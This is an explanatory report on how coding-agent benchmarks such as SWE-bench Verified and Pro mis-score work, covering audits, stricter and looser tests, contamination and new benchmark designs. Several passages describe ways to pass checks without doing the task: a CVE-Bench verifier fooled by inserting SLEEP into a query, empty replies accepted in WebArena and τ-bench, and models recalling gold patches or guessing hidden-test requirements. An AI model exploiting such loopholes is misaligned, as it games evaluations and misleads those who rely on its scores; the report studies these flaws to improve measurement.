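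It is less clear whether these patches should fail. A numeric password entered without quotation marks in Django's settings would cause an error, which Django's own fix prevents. But according to Yu, Cao and colleagues' summary, the issue is a request to pass the password in a different way and does not mention numbers. Wang and colleagues might well have classed these patches as undecided.

### Lower scores and a new order

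The researchers ran the new tests on 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on Verified at the end of 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The top score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and all 30 agents changed places. These five show the range:

| Agent | Original score | Score with new tests | Old and new place |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 1 → 5 |
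| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 65.4% | 2 → 1 |
| TRAE, June 2025 version | 75.2% | 58.0% | 7 → 18 |
| Sonar Foundation Agent with Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75.0% | 64.2% | 8 → 2 |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 71.8% | 61.2% | 20 → 11 |

Some reshuffling was unsurprising, since only 8.4 points had separated the first agent from the thirtieth. But the drops ranged from 10.6 to 18.4 points, which suggests the original tests passed more incorrect work from some agents than from others.

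The original tests' false acceptance rate for each agent can be estimated by assuming that the new tests are always right and that the original ones rejected no good patch. Under these assumptions, TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code failed to solve 37.8% of the tasks. The original tests passed its incorrect work on 16.6% of all tasks, so they accepted 44% of its failures (16.6/37.8). For live-SWE-agent, the rate was 35% (12.0/34.6). This difference was enough for the original tests to rank TRAE first, even though it solved fewer tasks.

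SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks but did no better than SWE-bench Verified. On a sample of 150 Pro tasks that at least one agent had passed, the average score fell by 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on Verified. OpenAI's later review of Pro also found tests with low coverage.

### Do the new tests reject good patches?

A stricter test suite can also lower scores by rejecting correct work. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 in which a test required some detail of the gold patch. One task was to stop pytest, a testing tool, from crashing when it displayed binary data. The gold patch happens to cut the displayed text to 42 characters, and a new test rejected anything longer.

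The researchers corrected the tests for these 53 tasks, and the figure of 2,184 rejected patches is based on the corrected tests. Without these tasks, the figure is 1,683, or 15.2% of the total. Almost a quarter of the rejections therefore come from tasks where the automatic process went wrong and people had to repair the result.

The paper describes the 53 tasks as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but this is a percentage of tasks, not of correct patches. Measuring how often the tests reject correct patches would require patches that people had independently judged correct. Two of the researchers read 100 rejected patches to sort them by type of error. They attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, and their scheme had no category for correct patches.

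The model judges whether a mutant behaves like the gold patch, and its verdicts agreed with human ones for 98 of 100 mutants. This supports the labels on the mutants, but agents' patches are more varied. GPT-5 starts from the gold patch and is told to write only wrong mutants, so it writes correct ones only by accident. The paper's example of a correct mutant differs from the gold patch only in a missing comment. Tests that accept such a mutant may still reject a valid patch that takes a different approach.

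The result doesn't depend on GPT-5 alone. In a trial on 50 tasks, tests from the open model GLM-4.7 rejected patches in 31 tasks, the same number as GPT-5's tests, although the average drop was 15.9 points with GLM-4.7's tests and 19.4 with GPT-5's. It seems safest to read the 19.8% as the share of passing patches that fail a stricter test suite. Most of these patches are probably wrong, but nobody has confirmed that each one is.

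### Why the figures differ

| Check | Passing patches examined | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: full test suites | 877 | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues: behaviour differs from the gold patch | 877 | 29.6% |
| Wang and colleagues: estimated to be certainly wrong | 877 | 11.0% |
| Yu, Cao and colleagues: UTBoost's tests | 11,041 | 1.0% |
| Yu, Cao and colleagues: SWE-ABS | 11,041 | 19.8% |
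| Yu, Cao and colleagues: SWE-ABS without the 53 tasks | 11,041 | 15.2% |

The gap between 11.0% and 19.8% probably comes largely from different definitions of a wrong patch. Wang and colleagues counted a divergent patch only if a person was certain it was wrong, while SWE-ABS counts every patch that fails a test, so an undecided patch is left out of the 11.0% but can be included in the 19.8%. The 29.6% is higher than both because it includes every difference in behaviour, whether or not it matters.

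The studies also used different models to write the tests. PatchDiff used GPT-4o mini and UTBoost used GPT-4o, both much weaker than GPT-5. UTBoost's 1.0% is therefore low more because tests that expose wrong patches are hard to write than because few patches are wrong. Finding no difference also doesn't prove that a patch is correct. In METR's study, maintainers found functional faults just by reading patches that had passed.

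The agents also differed. Those in the SWE-ABS study had passed over 70% of the tasks, so their passing patches covered more of the harder tasks, where the original tests may catch fewer errors.

These percentages are all shares of passing patches, not false acceptance rates. For the three agents that Wang and colleagues studied, the estimated 6.4 points of inflation imply a false acceptance rate of about 13%, if the original tests rejected no good patch. That is far below the 35% and 44% from SWE-ABS. Correcting a score on Verified for false acceptances will therefore give very different results depending on which of these values is used.

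### When an empty answer passes

In benchmarks outside coding, an agent can sometimes pass a task without doing anything. A program that returned nothing passed some of τ-bench's airline tasks, because the requests were impossible and doing nothing counted as correct. Zhu and colleagues found that only 6% of τ-bench's shop tasks were impossible requests, so the same program gains much less there.

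They found a similar flaw in WebArena, which tests how well agents carry out tasks on websites. For questions that have no answer, the stored answer is "N/A". A model judge compares the agent's reply with the stored answer, and it accepted an empty reply as correct. An agent that crashes at the start therefore gets the same credit as one that searches the site and reports that the information isn't there. This flaw, together with a text comparison that didn't penalize irrelevant additions to an answer, overstated agents' performance by between 1.4% and 5.2%.

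CVE-Bench tests whether AI agents can attack web applications. In one type of attack, the attacker sends queries to a database, using the command SLEEP to make it pause only if a guess about its contents is right, and learns the contents by timing the replies. The verifier only searched the database's log for the word SLEEP, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query, even if the database never executed it. This overstated performance by 32.5%.

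## Correct work that fails the tests

A correct patch can also fail. Suppose the developer who fixed the day-counting function put the leap-year rule in a new helper function, is_leap, and the hidden test calls that helper directly. A patch that puts the same rule inside the existing function counts every date correctly, but the test fails with an error because is_leap doesn't exist. This is a narrow test, which requires an implementation detail that is not in the task description. Now suppose the developer's pull request also made the function accept dates typed as text, and the tests check this, although the bug report covers only 29 February. This is a wide test, which checks for behaviour that is not in the task description.

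### Two tasks from SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI gives an example of each. The narrow test comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can draw diagrams of a program's classes. In the task pylint-4551, a user complains that the diagrams ignore type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The pull request that fixed this added a function named get_annotation, which the issue never mentions, and the test file imports that function by name. When Python can't import a name, it stops loading the file, so a patch that draws the diagrams correctly but has no function called get_annotation fails every test in the file.

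The wide test comes from SymPy, a symbolic mathematics library. Its function nthroot_mod looks for numbers whose n-th power leaves a given remainder when divided by p. In sympy-18199, a user reports that the function misses the answer 0 when 0 is valid. The pull request fixed this and two other reported problems, and made the function work when p is not prime. The task describes only the missing zero, but the tests cover all three problems. Models often fixed the missing zero correctly but failed the tests for the other two problems.

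A mismatch between a test and the task description can be seen as a fault in either one. In February 2026, OpenAI called tests with this problem narrow or wide, but by July it called the narrow kind "overly strict tests" and the wide kind "underspecified prompts".

### How a conversation becomes a bad task

The model receives only the opening message of an issue, but a conversation often follows. For instance, a maintainer asks for an example, the reporter supplies one, somebody notices a related fault, and the developer fixes both faults.

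In *PAIChecker*, Wang, Xu and He (2026) read the issues, discussions and code reviews behind all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In 68 of them (13.6%), the pull request and the issue did not match. Twelve of the pull requests resolved several issues, although the task described only one. In another twelve tasks, the reporter added necessary details later in the discussion, and in six, the pull request addressed a problem first raised in the discussion. The researchers counted missing details only if a maintainer had asked for them, reasoning that a model can hardly be expected to work out what someone who knows the project could not.

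The pull requests may also be faulty. Fourteen introduced new bugs and sixteen fixed the problem only partly, so somebody had to follow up later. The benchmark still uses the code from these pull requests as gold patches and their tests as the standard.

None of this did much harm in the original projects, where developers who weren't sure what to call a function could ask. On the benchmark, mismatches are most common among the tasks that agents fail. Of the 34 tasks that none of 131 leaderboard agents had solved, 14 (41.2%) were mismatched, compared with 5.7% of the tasks that more than a hundred agents had solved. Harder problems may attract longer discussions, so the mismatch did not necessarily cause each failure.

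### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In its 2024 screening for Verified, OpenAI excluded 61.1% of the sampled tasks because their tests might reject valid solutions. In February 2026, it checked how well the screening had worked.

OpenAI ran its model o3 on the benchmark 64 times and picked out the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. The faults were narrow tests in roughly 49 tasks (35.5%), wide tests in roughly 26 (18.8%) and other problems in roughly 7 (5.1%).

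The 59.4% covers only tasks that OpenAI chose because a strong model had trouble with them. A test that rejects correct work is one cause of such trouble, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. The 59.4% comes to about 82 tasks, so if the engineers were right, at least 16% of the 500 tasks in Verified are flawed, even if the 362 that OpenAI did not choose are all sound. The true share could be higher, because o3 may have solved some flawed tasks consistently by happening to choose what the tests required.

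The share of flawed tasks is also different from the false rejection rate. A test that requires a specific name still passes correct patches that happen to use that name, but if most correct patches use a different one, a single flawed task can produce many false rejections.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

Deng and colleagues had tried to prevent this in SWE-bench Pro by adding requirements and removing tests that were irrelevant to the task or too broad. They conceded that a correct solution might still fail the original tests.

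On 8 July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of Pro's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Those 286 then went through two separate reviews.

In one review, AI agents with access to the project's code investigated each task. They could run the tests and check whether the surrounding code supplied details that seemed to be missing from the instructions. After several rounds, a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. In total, 200 tasks were judged broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other review, five software engineers examined each task and formed their own opinion before looking at the automatic analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%.

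The faults fell into four main categories:

| Fault | What happens | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require one way of doing the task | False rejection |
| Underspecified prompt | The tests require something the prompt leaves out | False rejection |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt points to behaviour that the tests reject | False rejection |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the requested feature | False acceptance |

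The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests. Engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

Unlike the audit of Verified, this one started from the whole public set, so its percentages describe the benchmark better. However, the count leaves out broken tasks that the filter missed. The reviewers also saw only flagged tasks, so it is hard to know how many unflagged tasks they would have called broken.

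OpenAI, which withdrew its recommendation of Pro after this audit, had an obvious reason to find fault with the benchmark, because it sells some of the models that Pro tests. As of June 2026, its GPT-5.5 had scored 58.6% on Pro and Anthropic's Mythos 5 had scored 80.3%, according to a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from the developers' own documents. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that the audit came out in the same week as OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI had criticized Verified just as harshly, even though it helped create that benchmark, and people who don't sell models have since found similar problems.

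### Checks by other groups

In May 2026, VentureBeat reported on an audit by Datacurve, the company behind a rival coding benchmark called DeepSWE. Datacurve picked 30 tasks at random from Pro and 30 from DeepSWE, and ran ten model configurations on each task three times. It then used a model to judge whether each patch solved the problem. Pro's tests had accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE's tests.

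OpenAI counted broken tasks, while Datacurve counted wrong verdicts. If Datacurve's figures mean that the tests accept 8.5% of wrong solutions and reject 24% of correct ones, a flawless system would score 76% on Pro. A system's raw score would equal its true score at 0.085/(0.085 + 0.24), or about 26%. Any system with a higher true score would get a raw score that is too low.

Datacurve has an interest in the result too, since its own benchmark does far better. It used a model as the judge, and with only 30 tasks, the 24% could easily be off by ten points or more.

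*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) covers every task in Verified and every public task in Pro. Aggarwal and Hu asked two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to imagine competent developers who know the project and have read the task but have not seen the tests or the original fix. Each model then rated whether every reasonable correct patch from these developers would pass the tests, on a scale from 1 to 4, where 3 and 4 mean that some would fail. A task counted as overspecified only if both models scored it 3 or higher.

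Aggarwal and Hu first tried this on 206 tasks where earlier evidence suggested whether the task was overspecified. The models flagged 89% of the tasks that people had marked as overspecified and 4% of those that both reviewers and agents had found unproblematic. These were clear cases, so the models are probably less accurate on borderline ones. The rate of false alarms on Pro is unknown because there were no Pro tasks known to be sound.

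| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 Verified tasks that o3 often failed | 59.4% flawed, so at least 16.4% of all 500 |
| Wang, Xu and He | All of Verified | 13.6% with a pull request that doesn't match the issue |
| Aggarwal and Hu | All of Verified | 23% overspecified |
| OpenAI, July 2026, agent-assisted | Public part of Pro | 27.4% broken |
| OpenAI, July 2026, engineers | Public part of Pro | 34.1% broken |
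| Aggarwal and Hu | Public part of Pro | 35% overspecified |
| Datacurve | 30 Pro tasks | 24% of correct patches rejected |

The definitions differ, so close agreement between two rows may be partly luck. The 35% covers only overspecified tests, for instance, while OpenAI's figures also include low-coverage tests. The studies also aren't fully independent, because Aggarwal and Hu took some of their labelled tasks from OpenAI's 2024 screening. Still, OpenAI's commercial interest can't easily explain all of these results.

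### Scores above the ceiling

OpenAI's figures for Pro seem to imply a maximum score of about 75% to 77%, though OpenAI did not publish one. A low-coverage test doesn't stop a correct patch from passing, but the other faults might. In the agent-assisted review, 27.4% of tasks were broken and 4.1% had low-coverage tests, which leaves 23.3% with other faults. If no model could pass those tasks, the maximum score would be about 77%. The engineers' figures were 34.1% and 9.4%, which leaves 24.7% and a maximum of about 75%. These estimates are rough, partly because the engineers often found more than one fault in a task.

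Mythos 5 nevertheless scored 80.3%, or about 587 of the 731 tasks. By the agent-assisted count, 170 tasks had faults other than low coverage, which leaves 561. Mythos 5 must therefore have passed at least 26 of the 170, even if it passed all 561 others.

Later scores are higher still. A November 2026 leaderboard page from the coding-tools company Morph lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 89.9% in a collection of scores reported by developers. That is about 657 tasks, including at least 96 of the 170. (The best score in the uniform set-up run by Scale AI, the maker of Pro, was 61.5%, but it belongs to a different model.)

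Verified shows the same pattern. A model that failed all 82 flawed tasks could score at most 83.6%. R&D World's table lists Mythos 5 at 95.5%, so the model must have passed at least 59 of the 82.

Correcting Mythos 5's raw score of 80.3% with Datacurve's error rates gives (0.803 − 0.085)/(1 − 0.085 − 0.24), or 106%. No system can solve more than 100% of the tasks, so at least one of the two rates must be wrong for Mythos 5, even if both are right for the models Datacurve tested.

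Models must therefore be passing many tests that require something the task never states. They may infer some of these requirements from the surrounding code, for example by copying how the project names its functions or words its error messages. In Aggarwal and Hu's trial, both judges flagged four tasks that reviewers had considered fine. These tasks required details such as an exact error message or a fixed order for a list, but at least 90% of the leading agents had passed them. Evidently the agents tended to make the same choice as the original developer.

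Another explanation is that models remember the original solutions. The task django-14725 requires a new parameter, edit_only, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django had perhaps added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, and that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour. OpenAI says GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had thought almost impossible. It also found that leading models could reproduce some gold patches (the reference solutions) from memory.

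A model can guess a missing detail correctly when there are only a few natural choices, and the auditors may have called some fair tasks broken. Nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes. Aggarwal and Hu suggest asking models for the missing details, first with the issue alone and then with the project's code as well, and comparing models released at different times. A model that supplies a detail without seeing the code has probably memorized it.

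Inference does not help when the description suggests something different from what the test requires. In pylint-4661, a user asks that Pylint stop storing its data in its own folder in the home directory, and cites a standard location for such data. The hidden test requires a different location, meant for temporary files. None of the 30 leading submissions passed.

The explanation matters when comparing two models near the top of the table, because part of a lead at 85% or 90% may come from guessing or remembering what the tests require. Picking up a project's conventions is a useful programming skill, but remembering a parameter name from Django's release notes doesn't help fix a new bug.

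### Strict tests and loose tests

The obvious remedy is to loosen the tests. Aggarwal and Hu tried this on Verified, using patches that the 30 leading submissions had already produced:

1. They took the tasks that both judges had flagged, and collected patches that failed at least one fail-to-pass test but no pass-to-pass test. This gave 2,186 patches on 108 tasks.
2. Claude Opus 5.5 edited the tests to accept other reasonable solutions. It could see the gold patch but none of the agents' patches, and it could refuse if it thought the tests were fair.
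3. The researchers kept the new tests only if the unrepaired program still failed, the gold patch passed, and patches that had passed before still did.
4. They ran the failed patches again.

This produced usable tests for 93 of the 108 tasks, and 61% of the 2,186 patches now passed. In django-11790, for example, a login form had lost its limit on username length. The original test required the limit to be stored as the number 255, but many patches stored it as the text "255", which produces the same web page. Of the 23 failed patches the researchers reran, 22 passed the looser test.

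But any test will pass more patches if it checks less, so the researchers ran a control. They took 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged and told the model to loosen one requirement anyway. On these tasks, 29% of the failed patches then passed. Most of those patches came from five tasks. In four of the five, the original tests had correctly rejected the patches that the researchers inspected, because they fixed the reported case but missed a related one.

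Loosening a test can let bad work through, even when the original test was unfair. The new test for pylint-4661 accepts almost any full path that contains the name pylint. That includes the location the user asked for, but also /tmp/pylint, which nothing in the issue supports.

If every patch that passed the looser tests were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 of the 500 tasks. Aggarwal and Hu treat this as an upper limit. SWE-ABS, which added stricter tests, had moved the scores of many of the same agents in the opposite direction:

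| Agent | Stricter tests (SWE-ABS) | Original tests | Looser tests (Aggarwal and Hu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 62.2% | 78.8% | 87.8% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 65.4% | 77.4% | 86.0% |
| TRAE, June 2025 version | 58.0% | 75.2% | 83.0% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 61.2% | 71.8% | 81.8% |

The gap between the strict and the loose score is over 20 points for every agent, much more than the gaps between agents. SWE-ABS rechecked patches that had passed, and Aggarwal and Hu rechecked patches that had failed, so the two changes can be combined. Accepting all the new verdicts gives TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code and OpenHands with GPT-5 the same score, 71.2%, although they were seven points apart on the original tests.

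How strict a test should be depends partly on how often the system being tested is right. Suppose that loosening the tests cuts the false rejection rate from 25% to 5% but raises the false acceptance rate from 10% to 30%. If a system gets 80 of 100 tasks right, the change removes 16 false rejections and adds 4 false acceptances. If it gets only 20 right, the change removes 4 false rejections and adds 16 false acceptances. Strict tests therefore cause more errors as models improve. A firm that merges patches automatically might still prefer strict tests, because accepting a bad patch does it more harm than rejecting a good one.

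Another option is to leave the test unchanged and add the missing detail to the task description, as SWE-bench Pro did. This prevents some false rejections without accepting more bad patches, though it narrows the task.

DeepSWE avoids part of the problem by not taking its tests from a pull request. According to Epoch AI, its 113 tasks are original, and their hand-written verifiers check a program's observable behavior, however the model wrote it. Datacurve's error rates of 0.3% and 1.1% suggest that a benchmark can keep both kinds of error low, though so far they are based on 30 tasks and the company's own audit.

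## Where the problems come from: harvested, synthetic and privately written tasks

Suppose three benchmarks ask for the same repair to the day-counting function and use the same two hidden tests. The first took the bug report from a public library that fixed the fault in 2019. The second started with a working function and used a program to delete the leap-year rule. The third got the task from an engineer at the car-hire firm, who based it on the firm's unpublished code. In each case, a pass means that the patch satisfied the tests, but a model may have read the library's fix during training, which isn't possible for the firm's.

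Harvested tasks come from the records of real projects, as in SWE-bench. Synthetic tasks are problems that people or programs make up for the benchmark. Privately written tasks are real or realistic jobs that experts describe and keep out of public view. Some benchmarks mix these sources, for example by taking real code and removing part of it.

### What harvesting selects

Harvested tasks are work that somebody wanted done, but harvesting picks up only some kinds of work. Brand and Denain point out that SWE-bench's filter, which keeps only merged pull requests that changed the tests, favours small, isolated bugs. They cite an Amazon analysis that classed 87% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks as bug fixes. Nearly half of the tasks come from one project, Django, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. A high score is therefore mostly evidence that a model can make small repairs to a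 few well-known Python programs, whose code and history are especially likely to be in its training data.

### Testing for contamination

OpenAI checked SWE-bench Verified for contamination (tasks or solutions seen in training) by using GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and 15 turns to draw the same information out of the other model. GPT-5 could reword its questions, change the other model's system prompt or write the opening words of its reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new detail about the task had appeared. Because GPT-5 could have accidentally revealed the solution, another judge checked the strongest cases for leaks, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

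All three models turned out to know some of the answers:

- GPT-5.2 saw part of the description of a Django task, about a login function that queries the database when there is no username. It reproduced the fix, including a check for a missing password that the hint didn't mention.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that a fix to Astropy had changed, and quoted a two-line comment from the code word for word.
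- Gemini 3 Flash received only the ID of a task about usernames that end in a line break. It described the fault and gave the corrected pattern for checking usernames.

These examples show that contamination exists, but not how much it raises scores. OpenAI gave no count of the affected tasks, and a model that reproduces a fix after some prompting may not use it while working on the bug. A model can also retain how a fix works without retaining its wording, so failure to reproduce the patch doesn't prove that the patch wasn't in its training data. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, where no model produced a complete gold patch word for word.

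Another approach is to keep collecting issues that are too recent for a model to have seen. *SWE-rebench* (2025) automates the collection and runs all the models on its own leaderboard. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) found that the same agents scored much lower on its fresh issues than on SWE-bench. The new issues may have been harder, and *SWE-rebench* notes that developers had tuned many scaffolds on parts of SWE-bench.

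Among the fresh issues, the best agent solved 22.96% of those from projects that SWE-bench also uses, but only 18.89% of those from other projects, even though the other projects were generally smaller and simpler. A model can't have memorized fixes that didn't exist when it was trained. If the gap isn't chance, it probably reflects familiarity with the projects themselves, and removing known solutions from the training data would not eliminate that advantage.

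### Where memory helps most

If a description contains everything the tests require, a strong model can work out the fix, and remembering it mostly saves time. Memory matters more when the tests require something nobody could deduce. For example, django-14725 calls for an option that lets people edit existing records in a web form without adding new ones. A developer could reasonably name it "allow_new" or "no_create", but the tests accept only "edit_only", the name GPT-5.2 remembered.

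Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and the tests for 20 of them require a name that the task description doesn't state. Two models each write correct patches for 48 of the 80 fully described tasks and 12 of the other 20, a rate of 60% on both. One model has to guess the names, gets them right in 2 of its 12 correct patches, and scores 50% overall. The other has memorized the names, so all 12 pass and it scores 60%. The ten-point lead comes entirely from a lower false rejection rate. OpenAI concluded that progress on Verified increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

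### Problems made for the benchmark

Benchmark designers can avoid known solutions by writing new problems. Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand in 2021 because the public code they trained their models on already contained answers to many programming exercises. Each problem asks for a single function. These tasks are easy to understand and grade, but they cover a small part of a programmer's job. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts HumanEval with SWE-bench, where a model also has to search a large program for the fault and check that the repair works. HumanEval has been public since 2021, so its problems are no longer new to models either.

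Programs can generate far more tasks. SWE-smith, which Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *FrontierCS 2*, inserts bugs into a working project so that some of its existing tests fail. If it deleted the leap-year rule from the day-counting function, the test for February 2024 would fail, and restoring the deleted lines would be a known correct fix. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) reports that SWE-smith and two other automatic systems have together produced tens of thousands of tasks, mainly for training.

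Inserting a bug into a working program avoids one common cause of false rejections. The tests were written for the working program, so they call functions that already exist, and a correct repair doesn't depend on guessing the name of a new one. But the method keeps only the bugs that the existing tests can catch. It also produces no requests for new features and no disagreements about how the program should behave, since the right behaviour is whatever the program did before. If the project is public, the model may have seen the original code.

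### MirrorCode: an existing program supplies the answers

In *MirrorCode*, which Epoch AI developed with METR and released in June 2026, a model has to write an entire program that reproduces one of 25 existing command-line tools, such as a data converter or a programming-language interpreter, without seeing the tool's code. The model gets the documentation and some example tests, and it can run the original program any number of times to see its output.

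The verifier runs both programs on hundreds or thousands of inputs, and the model's version passes only if every output is identical to the original's. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden from the model, so it can't pass by storing a table of the visible answers. Epoch AI also grades the model's version on a separate system that doesn't have the original, so a thin wrapper that calls the original would fail.

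This largely solves the problem of unstated requirements. If a test depends on the exact wording of an error message, the model can trigger the error in the original and read it. However, the original counts as correct by definition, so if it mistakenly treated 1900 as a leap year, the new version would have to do so too. The verifier also doesn't check whether anyone could maintain the code.

At release, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. No model solved any of the largest tasks, though failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests. In the benchmark's best-known result, Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that the job would take an engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks. Strictly, this result is also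 a failure, because the best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed one for a rarely used command that edits dates.

Epoch AI's current leaderboard drops the small programs and generally allows ten times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), so its scores can't be combined with these launch figures to show a trend.

The original programs are mostly open source, and models have probably seen their code. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorization. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild some that did, which suggests that memorization was not the main reason for success. Epoch AI doesn't rule out that memorization helped.

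### FrontierCS 2: beating deleted research code

For 47 of the 48 tasks in FrontierCS 2, Mang and colleagues took the code released with a research paper and deleted the part that implemented the paper's main idea. An AI agent has five hours to write a replacement that does better than the original. The tasks come from 13 areas of computer science, including databases, security and robotics.

One task concerns a method that speeds up video generation by calculating some parts exactly and estimating others. The agent's version must take at most 96% of the original's time, and its picture quality must stay close to the original's on three measures. The agent can submit as many patches as it likes and gets a score for each on a development set. It then chooses a final patch, which the verifier runs on hidden workloads that include new inputs, such as different random seeds or database queries.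 To pass, the patch must meet every threshold on every workload.

Setting the bar above the original also limits what a model can gain from memory. The agent has no internet access, and even if it reproduced the deleted video code perfectly from memory, it would only match the original's speed, which isn't enough. Remembering the paper's idea could still save the agent hours of work.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best in the October 2026 results, passing 58% of the tasks. None of the other 11 agents passed half, and all of them failed the same 16 tasks. Each agent tried each task only once, and with 48 tasks the standard error of a score near 58% is about seven points, so small differences between agents mean little.

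A failure here doesn't necessarily mean bad work. On the video task, GPT-6 Astra's version was faster than the original on every clip and, on average, closer to the exact calculation. It failed because the picture quality of two clips fell outside the allowed range, but a researcher might well consider it an improvement. Passing solutions can also differ greatly in ways their scores don't reflect. In a task on looking up database entries without revealing which one is wanted, Muse Wonder 1.0 found a way to send far less data per lookup than any other successful agent, yet GPT-6.1 Sol received a slightly higher score for a much smaller reduction.

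### A prompt that leaves little to ask

MirrorCode and FrontierCS 2 have a measurable standard of success, and their designers can make tasks harder by choosing larger programs or raising the thresholds. Another way to make a task fair is to write down everything the verifier will check. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) quotes an example from Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which the agent has to write a faster replacement for the code that NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, uses to check whether two networks have the same structure.

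The prompt gives the new library's name and the folder it must work from. It lists features the agent can ignore and includes a note that Python treats 1 and True as equal. It also describes the hidden verifier, which has two parts. The first compares the results with NetworkX 3.4.2 on several kinds of network, including empty ones. The second measures speed on pairs of random networks with 300 points each and requires the new library to be at least 5,000 times faster on average.

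The description of this task leaves little room for misunderstanding, so the tests should rarely reject a valid solution. But the agent also doesn't have to do the work that comes before programming, such as finding out which features people use, how much speed they need, and why the old code works as it does. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, lists other things that users expect without asking, such as reusing the project's existing code, following its conventions and writing tests that catch real bugs. Cognition built its own benchmark, FrontierCode, around such expectations, so it has an interest in contrasting them with what other benchmarks test, though it also praises Terminal-Bench as a measure of pure model intelligence.

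### What users actually write

In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of replacing polished task descriptions with the kind of requests that users send. They started with 718 opening requests from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' sessions with coding agents. Of these requests, 88% contained only the problem, or the problem and a few extras such as a link, compared with 7% of the descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and Pro. Users wrote 87% of the requests casually, while 94% of the benchmark descriptions were formal.

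The researchers then chose 381 tasks from the two benchmarks whose descriptions contained enough kinds of information to take apart. GPT-5.4 sorted the sentences of each bug report into the problem, the desired behaviour, the steps to reproduce it, the software environment and everything else. For feature requests, the categories were the feature, the reason for wanting it and everything else. The model then rewrote the text in a casual style. By leaving out some categories, the researchers could produce shorter requests for the same task, with the same code and tests. Seven models tried the original descriptions and the realistic versions, three times each:

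| Model | Original text | Realistic text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% |

The average drop was 6.4 percentage points, and it was larger for bug fixes (9.1 points) than for feature requests (3.7). MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to second, but the evidence that the order really changed is weak. Kim and colleagues report that it gained 3.7 points relative to Qwen3.7 Plus and call this significant, but the scores in their table show a gain of only 1.5 points.

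To find out which missing details mattered, they removed one category at a time and retested four of the models. The casual style made no consistent difference. For bug fixes, leaving out the reproduction steps, the environment and the extras together lowered scores by 1.8 points, and leaving out the desired behaviour as well lowered them by another 8.0. For feature requests, removing the reason lowered scores by 3.4 points on average, mostly because of one model.

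Part of the drop may come from the tests. If a request no longer specifies that the day-counting function should return a negative number for reversed dates, a sensible patch could raise an error instead, and the test would still reject it. Removing the desired behaviour from the request makes the task harder and the tests less fair, and the study doesn't separate the two effects.

The experiment didn't let the agent ask what the user wanted, as it could in real use. The study also left out the strongest models, which may be better at guessing. Still, it gives a rough idea of how much a score can depend on a kind of help that most users don't give.

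### Tasks kept private

Privately written tasks can keep some of the mess of real work without putting the answers on the internet. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), unrelated to Kim and colleagues' benchmark despite the name, uses code licensed from companies. Its tasks include correcting bills, calculating taxes and moving customers to a new system, and the agent has to learn each company's rules from that company's code. In September 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5.1, solved 38.8% of the tasks.

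Leading models score over 90% on SWE-bench Verified, but contamination alone may not explain the gap between those scores and the scores on the company tasks, because the company tasks are also a different kind of work. Each model tried every company task eight times, which reduces the effect of luck in individual runs. But there are only ten tasks, so one that a model always passes or always fails still moves its score by ten points.

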